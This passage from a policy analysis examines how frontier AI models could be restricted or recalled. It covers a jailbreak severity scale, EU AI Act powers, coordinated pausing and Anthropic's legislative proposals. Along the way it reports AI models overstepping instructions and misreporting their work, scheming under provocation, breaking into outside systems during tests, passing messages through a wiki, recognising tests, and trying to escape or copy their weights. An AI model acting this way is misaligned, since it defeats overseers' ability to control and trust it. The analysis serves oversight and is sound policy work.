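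During the shutdown, Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that a real fix was impossible because a model that can write secure code can also recognise insecure code. Anthropic did block the reported technique without removing Fable 5's ability to program. But the rise in wrongly blocked coding requests suggests that Mowshowitz was partly right, since the classifier could not cleanly separate the two uses.

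In practice Anthropic carried the burden of persuasion, because Fable 5 stayed offline until Commerce was satisfied. If Anthropic had carried only the burden of production, its tests on weaker models would probably have been enough, because they provided a specific explanation that others could check. Anthropic had already reported on 12 June that other public models could find the same flaws. But Commerce never said what standard it was applying, so the next developer cannot tell whether it would have to show that a jailbreak is harmless, block it, or both.

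### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic drew the lesson that developers and governments needed a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Spencer Fane notes that its model is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

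| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find | Already public |

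The sum of the four scores places a finding at one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is.

Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think the formula understates the danger. They might do so if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with others. They cannot lower the level, which stops a developer from calculating a high score and then explaining it away.

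Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The same finding today would provide no gain, because every scanner already detects the flaw. It would also be less dangerous, since attackers and defenders now have other ways to find it.

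On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would probably be rated CJS-0 because weaker models could produce the same results, even though the technique was simple and so would have scored high for ease of use. The scale therefore comes close to settling the June dispute in Anthropic's favour. It measures what a jailbreak has given an attacker, whereas officials were worried about what a model as capable as Mythos might provide next. Assessors could raise the level for that reason, but the formula would not require it.

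A developer can also get around the rule against lowering a score by choosing a broad set of existing tools for comparison at the start. This reduces the measured capability gain, and a gain of zero ends the scoring. Competitors' models count as existing tools, so one company's weak safeguards could make a jailbreak of another company's model look less serious. An assessor would have to decide, for example, whether help counts as already available if an attacker could get it by spending $300 to jailbreak Grok 4.5.

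### Who would do the scoring

Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how fast to respond to jailbreaks of its own models. It says it will start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, which means that Anthropic itself judges severity, at least at first. It has also opened a channel for anyone to report a suspected cyber jailbreak of Fable 5. Researchers do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement and can report the same jailbreak to other companies.

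Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers have an incentive to score jailbreaks of their own models too low, because they like to advertise that those models have withstood attack. They support the CJS scale but want researchers to be able to appeal a score to an independent expert. If a company overrode the expert, its leaders would have to sign off and the override would appear in published statistics. They also propose that, in the longer term, an independent clearinghouse score jailbreaks and notify every affected developer.

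CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and score it on four axes that differ slightly from those of the CJS scale. One axis, depth, measures whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also while the model carries out a long task as an agent. The CJS scale has no separate axis for depth, which matters a great deal for hacking. A government assessor could also have tested Amazon's claim before Commerce acted on it. The drawback is that CAISI would be assessing evidence for Commerce, its own department.

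In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system, also modeled on CVSS. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes, which suggests that the industry is converging on what to measure. A government would still need to decide which score justifies taking a model off the market.

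### What a misalignment scale would need

A similar scale for misalignment could keep some of these axes but would have to change the most important one. An attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains nothing from a jailbreak, but a model that lies to its users harms them even if every competing model lies too. A misalignment scale should therefore measure the harm a model could do with the access it has in normal use, regardless of how other models behave. It should also consider whether anyone could undo the harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already separates reversible threats from irreversible ones.

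Breadth would be easy to apply to misalignment. The same Risk Report distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and pervasive misalignment would score higher. The scale could replace ease of weaponisation with how little provocation the behaviour needs. Apollo usually had to tell the early version of Claude Opus 4 to pursue a goal "at any cost" before it schemed. A model that schemes under ordinary instructions is more worrying.

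A jailbreak is less dangerous if few people can find it, so discoverability would have to work in reverse for deception, which is more dangerous when few people can detect it. A model that openly refuses to stop would score lower on this axis than one that falsely reports having stopped.

The scale would also need a separate confidence rating, because a misaligned model may recognise a retest and behave well in it. If a developer could lower the score by failing to reproduce the behaviour, the models best at recognising tests would get the lowest scores. The CJS rule against lowering a score would be useful here, with an exception for a developer that can show what caused the original result.

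Two earlier cases show how hard it would be to weight the axes. The early version of Opus 4 attempted serious harm, but mostly under strong provocation and not very competently. GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its instructions and misreported its work, which is usually less harmful each time but could happen to any customer. A simple sum might give both models the same score, although the main remedy for the first is to limit what the model can reach, and for the second it is a model that reports its work honestly.

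## The EU AI Act: a rebuttable presumption, expert alerts and a recall power

When the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline, it had published no rule on which findings justify withdrawing a model. The EU had already legislated for such decisions in its AI Act of 2024, which allows the European Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose AI models. These are models that can do many kinds of task, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission's AI Office does most of the enforcement work and has had these powers since 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted this year, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that they did not postpone the powers over general-purpose models.

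### The presumption of systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion operations a second, would pass that figure in about 29 days.

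Training compute is a crude measure of danger, but a developer knows the figure early, often before it has a finished model to test. The provider, the Act's term for the company that puts the model on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, but it must then justify the designation itself, using criteria such as test results, the size of the model and whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU use it.

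A provider whose model is in this class can still release it without the Commission's approval. The provider must test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The EU therefore keeps a presumption of release but requires providers of the most capable models to look for warning signs. This makes it harder for them to avoid setting off a trigger by testing little.

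### How a provider can rebut it

A provider can submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The arguments must show that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. A developer might argue that it used the compute to train a narrow scientific skill. The Commission must reject the arguments if they are insufficiently substantiated and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk, in the wording reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

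The provider bears the burden of persuasion, because the model stays in the stricter class if doubt remains. Article 52 does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission decides.

If the Commission itself designated the model, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after any decision to keep the designation. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. Article 52 does not expressly extend this right to a provider whose rebuttal the Commission has rejected. That provider would probably have to go to the EU courts.

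### From an expert alert to a recall

The presumption depends on how a developer trained a model, not on anything the model has done. A finding about a particular model follows a different route:

| Step | What it requires | How the provider can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class | Article 90 provides no hearing |
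| Request for information (Article 91) | A stated purpose, such as checking compliance | Discuss the request if the AI Office offers talks, then answer accurately |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | Too little information to judge compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate | Explain its own tests and safeguards, then give access |
| Order to reduce the risk (Article 93) | An evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk | Comment, offer commitments or go to court |
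| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate | The same |

The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts recruited by the European Commission. A majority of all members, or 31 if every seat is filled, must vote for an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The regulation's preamble says a majority is required because of the possible consequences for the provider. The alert must also describe the facts and the panel's reasons.

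"Reason to suspect" is a low standard, similar to the "may present" test in US chemical law. Both are low because meeting them leads only to an inquiry. But the EPA must order tests once it has made its findings, whereas *Article 90* says the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so it doesn't have to act. It can also act without an alert.

From this point the Commission bears the burden. It can appoint outside experts to evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can do this before release. Article 92 does not expressly provide for this, and the Act exempts much of what happens before a model reaches the market, so a developer could dispute it.

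Article 93 requires a formal evaluation before the Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk, but it does not repeat that condition for restricting or recalling the model. A literal reading would let the Commission recall a model on weaker evidence than it would need to demand a better filter, but EU courts would be unlikely to accept this. The general principle of proportionality requires the Commission to choose the least burdensome measure that would work, so a recall probably needs at least as strong a case as an order to reduce a risk.

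The burden is formally on the Commission at this stage, so the provider does not have to prove that its model is safe. But the Commission needs only a serious concern backed by evidence, which can exist even when harm is less likely than not. Evenly balanced evidence could therefore be enough for an order.

Before ordering a measure, the Commission must normally state its grounds and give the provider at least ten working days to comment. Anthropic had far less warning than that in June. In an emergency, the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards. A provider can also offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make these binding and close the case. If the provider sues instead, the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

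The model remains on sale until the Commission orders otherwise, so a slow inquiry favours the provider. The main pressure to cooperate is the threat of a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the Act, ignores an order, refuses access to a model, or gives incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

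### The Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to a burden-shifting release rule than the Act does. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed. A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, whereas a company that does not sign must show this by other adequate means.

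Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory must do a full risk assessment before it releases a model with systemic risk. The assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model, and lists misalignment and deception among the possible causes. Every assessment therefore covers misalignment, which many of the companies' own policies barely mention.

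The signatory must then explain why it considers the risk acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case asked for something similar.

A signatory has to reopen the assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its explanation. The Code's examples include:

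- one of the conditions it named in advance has occurred;
- the model's abilities, inclinations or access to tools have changed materially, or are about to;
- people are using the model in materially different ways;
- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- new evidence suggests that the earlier tests were a poor guide to real use.

The fourth example matters for a developer whose models share training methods. OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face could be a reason to reassess a similar model that took no part in it. The last example could cover a discovery that a model recognises when it is being tested, even if the model has done nothing wrong. If the developer is changing the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also update the assessment at least every six months.

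A signatory to the Code may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it cannot determine this, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Doubt therefore counts against release, and the Code requires a safety margin for errors in the tests. In 2026 Anthropic removed an equivalent withdrawal duty from its own policy, but it still has this one as a signatory.

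The familiar weakness is that the developer sets the criteria and decides whether it has met them. The AI Office receives a report on each model but does not approve the release. The Code does regulate how a company organises the release decision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four separate responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring risk management, and providing assurance that it works. Signatories must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. These requirements make it harder for a launch team to clear its own model unchecked, but everyone involved may still work for the developer.

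### What the Commission has done since August 2026

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received requests, some about safety and security and others about copyright and transparency. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about the duties that come with that status.

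At first the requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the office. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office found those documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed in October that both companies and several Chinese ones had received requests. *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (Inside IT, 2026) also reports her view that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

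The scientific panel has influenced the inquiry, though the Commission has not announced any alert from it. Its members contributed questions for the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the office also wanted information about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Harder monitoring would leave less evidence about misalignment, which is a warning sign even if nobody has caught a model misbehaving.

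At least one incident affected the EU. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said the company had filed an incident report, but its spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it. Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code gives signatories five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. Whether OpenAI's report was late depends on when it reached the Commission and whether using a wiki as a message board counts as a serious incident.

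On 11 September, Regnier said that the Commission could "in extreme cases" restrict, withdraw or recall AI models. It has not come close to doing so. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, but the Commission's statement suggests that these tests are not a formal evaluation under Article 92.

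The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters in October that the exemption covers the two companies' tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The exemption best protects unreleased models, so it is a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol if Sol was already on sale in the EU during the tests. Even if the tests are exempt, the Commission could ask whether OpenAI and Anthropic should have reassessed the models they were selling because of what they learned from the tests. That question concerns released products, and the Code's trigger for incidents involving similar models fits it well.

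The Commission would still depend heavily on what the companies tell it. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups urge EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them, including the training compute figures that determine which models the presumption covers.

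## Proposals for a binding rule, and the objections

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission has to justify taking a model off the market, and the model usually stays on sale in the meantime. Three other proposals would make models easier to stop. The oldest, from 2023, would have every leading developer pause when any of them finds a dangerous model. Anthropic published another in June 2026 as a guide for legislators, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further in an essay on 30 November. All three would require every leading model to be tested even if nothing had gone wrong, so none is purely a trigger rule.

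### Coordinated pausing

When Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed their scheme in 2023, developers had begun testing for dangerous capabilities, but it was unclear what they should do if they found one. The scheme has five steps:

1. Testers evaluate each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to any already in use and stops publishing related research.
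3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
5. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold.

Failing a set of tests triggers the pause, but Alaga and Schuett did not say how bad a result should count as a failure. They wanted a very high threshold because a pause is disruptive, but they also wanted to avoid missing dangerous models. They suggested that, to be cleared, a model might have to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. This would help catch a model that had only learned to pass the original tests.

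The judge depends on which of four versions developers or legislators adopt:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or a third party | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | An outside auditor | The other developers, through penalties | The developers jointly |
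| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator, advised by the auditor |

Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor came close to the best balance between what would benefit society and what developers might accept. They saw the voluntary version as a stopgap. Even a contract might fail, because a developer could pay the penalty and carry on.

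The scheme is unusual because one company's test result stops work at other companies, which makes false alarms disruptive. Suppose six developers each test two new models a year, all twelve models are safe, and each has a 10% chance of failing its test by mistake. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 72%, and each false alarm would stop similar work at all six companies. If each model had only a 1% chance of failing by mistake, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 11%.

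Alaga and Schuett wrote about dangerous capabilities but noted that the scheme could also use alignment tests. A shared pause would make sense if the misalignment came from a training method that every developer used, but it would achieve little if the cause was one company's mistake, as when Anthropic left a dataset out of the training of early versions of Claude Opus 4.

A coordinated pause could also violate US antitrust law. Lawfare explains that it would automatically be illegal if a court saw it as an agreement to restrict output, and that the risk depends on how much commitment a given version of the pause requires. Alaga and Schuett, who are not antitrust specialists, expected that separate agreements with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, would avoid the problem.

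### Anthropic's legislative framework

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes duties for developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train, the same figure as in the EU Act. The duties would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. They would have to publish the results in system cards and in a risk report at least every six months.

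Each developer would regularly have to bring in an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and publish a review of the report's conclusions. Developers might look for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high.

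Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the framework, compared this system to aviation safety and wrote that the release of models that fail high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". The framework itself is more tentative. It offers powers to block models as options that legislators can combine. Under the main option, an agency could act if it found one of four violations:

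- the developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer had corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could seek limits on models already in use.

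Only the last violation is a warning sign about a model. The others involve poor evidence, and penalising them makes it harder for a developer to avoid a trigger by testing badly. To be cleared after a missing report, a developer only has to publish it. For a dangerous model, the developer would presumably have to change the model or its safeguards until the assessments no longer found a "significant" risk, a term the framework does not define.

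The framework does not clearly cover inconclusive evaluations. Apollo's inconclusive three-day test of GPT-6 Astra might count as too short, which would be a violation. But if Apollo had been given a month and had still reached no conclusion because the model kept recognising the tests, there would be no violation and the model could stay on the market. Doubt would then favour the developer, whereas under Anthropic's own 2025 policy it counted against release. Legislators could fix this by adding inconclusive evaluations to the list.

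Evidence of misalignment would more often lead to a report than to a ban. If a model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, and this materially increased the risk of catastrophe, the developer would have 15 days to tell the agency. The developer would not have to report deception in a test designed to provoke it. This exclusion is reasonable, because otherwise the developers that looked hardest for deception would have the most incidents to report, but it would also have covered Apollo's findings about the early version of Opus 4. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, overstepping instructions and misreporting its work, would probably not have been serious enough to report.

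The evaluator also does not have to finish its review before a release. A developer would publish its own system card when it released a more capable model, and the outside review might come months later.

### Amodei's training pauses and the six-week delay

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and "pacing the frontier". Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

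The new outline would apply earlier in a model's life than the June framework, which concentrated on release. According to passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as release. The earlier coverage matters for misalignment because a model can do harm before any customer has access to it, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed.

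Amodei considered two ways to slow development (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). One is to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. The other, which he prefers because it rewards companies for making models safer, is to block the training or deployment of certain models. The block would apply when a model reaches a capability threshold "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and the developer would have to make those improvements to clear the model. Amodei suggested that Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted.

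It is still unclear how large an improvement would be enough, or what counts as an "unacceptable risk to the public", the standard Amodei proposes for government blocks. He does want a well-defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions.

Under the speed limit, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. The wait would apply even without a warning sign, and the developer would not have to prove anything when it ended. But it would give testers a chance to find a warning sign before the company could use the model to help build a successor.

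Anthropic will try a 14-day version of this wait. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of data) by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei said Anthropic might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

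The delay therefore had no trigger, and clearance depended on whether Anthropic itself was satisfied. Two other decisions that Amodei described were closer to a trigger rule. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models after finding that the classifiers meant to stop misuse were not good enough, and it had limited the internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

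Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. The same modelling suggests that the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic continued the practice, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months. These estimates are very uncertain, and they measure only lost time, so they leave out the benefit if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal.

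### Waiting for a warning sign

The main argument for triggers is that they save effort. In the hypothetical example above of 1,000 models, developers have to defend only the 135 that set off the trigger, and scarce evaluators can concentrate on those. Triggers can also win support from people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive. Karnofsky made this case for if-then commitments.

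Amodei's June essay similarly argues that a detailed law in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers, because it was unclear then what form the risks would take. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that waiting for evidence before passing binding rules is a gamble. California took nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law. That delay is a good reason to write the rule now, even if it has no effect on most models until a trigger is met.

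Wasil and colleagues, in *Affirmative safety*, would require developers to show from the start that their models are safe. A dangerous model may show no sign of danger, and under a trigger rule its developer can release it without explaining why it is safe. In the same example, ten of the 50 dangerous models never set off the trigger. A permanent requirement would not produce better tests, and a model that recognises tests could mislead its developer under either rule. But a clean result from a doubtful test would no longer be enough for release.

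A trigger also gives developers a reason not to look for warning signs. Mandatory testing is the obvious remedy, and all three proposals include some form of it. It works only if somebody checks the quality of the tests, because a developer could otherwise meet the requirement with easy ones. Alaga and Schuett warned that developers who test their own models can, even unintentionally, keep the results below the danger threshold. Anthropic's framework helps prevent this by making a rushed or restricted evaluation a violation in itself.

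Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. This is a problem for both triggers and permanent burdens. Any safety case will rest on unprincipled judgments, and companies will be under great pressure to continue, so Westover expects that auditors would end up approving dangerous models. Waiting to block models until they are dangerous could also be too late.

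If Westover is right about the evidence, a strictly applied burden of persuasion would stop every model above the danger threshold. Amodei would probably think that goes too far. Lifland would welcome it, because he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the US seeks a deal with China. Lifland and Westover both work on the AI Futures Project's blog, where Lifland argues for capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap avoids the need to judge whether a particular model is safe, but it doesn't reward developers for making their models safer.

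Westover's objection is strongest for misalignment in very capable models. It is weaker for jailbreaks, because a developer can block a technique and let other people try to get past the fix. A rule might therefore use clearance for faults testers can check, and a cap or fixed wait for those they cannot.

### Weak findings and rivals

People wary of regulation worry about the opposite mistake, that a regulator acting on weak evidence could take a useful model away from millions of people. Critics said this happened when Claude Fable 5 was shut down over a jailbreak its developer considered trivial. Amodei concedes in the June essay that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated tradeoffs.

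Anthropic's framework contains several possible protections. An agency could act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its decisions in expedited court review. These limits would make it hard to shut down a model over a verbal warning. They would also stop an agency from acting on its own strong evidence of a danger the evaluator had missed. The exception for imminent catastrophic risks concerns how quickly a remedy can take effect, and does not clearly remove that limit.

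Competitors may also exploit a trigger. Alaga and Schuett point out that if developers used different auditors, a company that was behind might want to set off a pause to catch up. It would have to pause its own similar models too, but a company far enough behind might not have any. One protection would be to accept findings from anyone but have a disinterested evaluator reproduce them before a lengthy pause. Fear of falling behind can also keep companies from joining such a scheme. *Response to Coordinated pausing*, a LessWrong post, argued that developers would need clearer reasons to accept the disadvantages of joining.

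### Whether evidence of misalignment would persuade developers

A rule triggered by signs of misalignment is useless if the people who have to act on it do not believe the evidence. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in a 2024 post, *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*, that a company whose AI systems do most of its research might not stop even if it caught one of them trying to escape. Sceptical colleagues could call the attempt an isolated oddity, and anyone who wanted to continue could point out that competitors would not wait. More flagrant behaviour, such as an obvious attempt to seize power, would be more convincing, but a misaligned model might have no reason to do anything so conspicuous.

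Developers have since acted on weaker evidence than an escape. OpenAI halted some research runs after the Hugging Face intrusion, and it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But these decisions set OpenAI back far less than stopping would set back the company in Shlegeris's example, because the halted runs resumed under tighter controls and customers could still use GPT-6 Astra. A company that relies on the suspect model for most of its research would have to shut down much of its work, and would have a stronger motive to find an innocent explanation for the evidence.

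A developer could usually meet a burden of production by explaining that the model was role-playing, but to meet a burden of persuasion it would need evidence of this, such as an experiment in which the behaviour disappeared when testers removed the fictional setting. That result would be weak evidence if the model had also become more likely to detect that it was being tested.

Defining the trigger by what the model did would also help. Sceptics can argue indefinitely about whether a model is misaligned, but people can usually tell from logs whether it tried to copy its weights to an unauthorised server. Irving (2026) makes a related point in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* about promises to pause if competitors also pause. Such promises require companies to act on ambiguous evidence about what others will do, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. A trigger based on a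 recorded action leaves them less to interpret, though it would miss a model that deceives its overseers without breaking any technical rule.

### Choosing the judge

The developer has the best access to the evidence and can stop a model within minutes. It also loses the most from stopping it, and it can change the standard, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Letting a developer stop its own model at any time makes sense, but it makes much less sense for the developer to be the only one deciding when the model is safe to use again.

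Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given such access to METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. For detecting misalignment, this is much better than testing a finished model for a few days, because an embedded evaluator can see whether the company's monitoring works as described and may notice a problem during training. Amodei's proposed law would require companies to accept embedded evaluators. Until such a law passes, Anthropic can end the arrangement, and evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it. The June framework suggests pooled funding and a waiting period before evaluators take jobs with developers. Both would suit embedded evaluators too.

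Access does not give an evaluator authority to stop a deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator cannot block a deployment under a proposal OpenAI published eight days before Anthropic's, whereas Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse one. An evaluator without that power can still be useful if someone else must decide what to do when it objects. Otherwise the developer can release the model despite the objection.

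A government agency can bind every developer and does not lose revenue when it stops a model. But it may lack expertise, and political leaders may press it to favour or punish particular companies. Lifland thinks the current state of risk assessment makes disputed judgments unavoidable, but would still rather have the government make them than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own activities.

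A court is more independent than an agency and has to give reasons, but it is slow and depends on evidence that others collect. One option in Anthropic's framework would require the agency to sue before it could fine a developer or block a model. In an emergency, a temporary ban could take effect at once and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would therefore have to produce its evidence quickly. If the concern were misalignment, that period would have to be long enough to investigate a model that may behave well whenever anyone is watching.

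Courts could also judge a release after it had caused harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. A developer would then have a reason to take a warning sign seriously even if an agency had cleared the model. The threat of damages is a weaker deterrent in the worst cases, since a company cannot pay more than it is worth.
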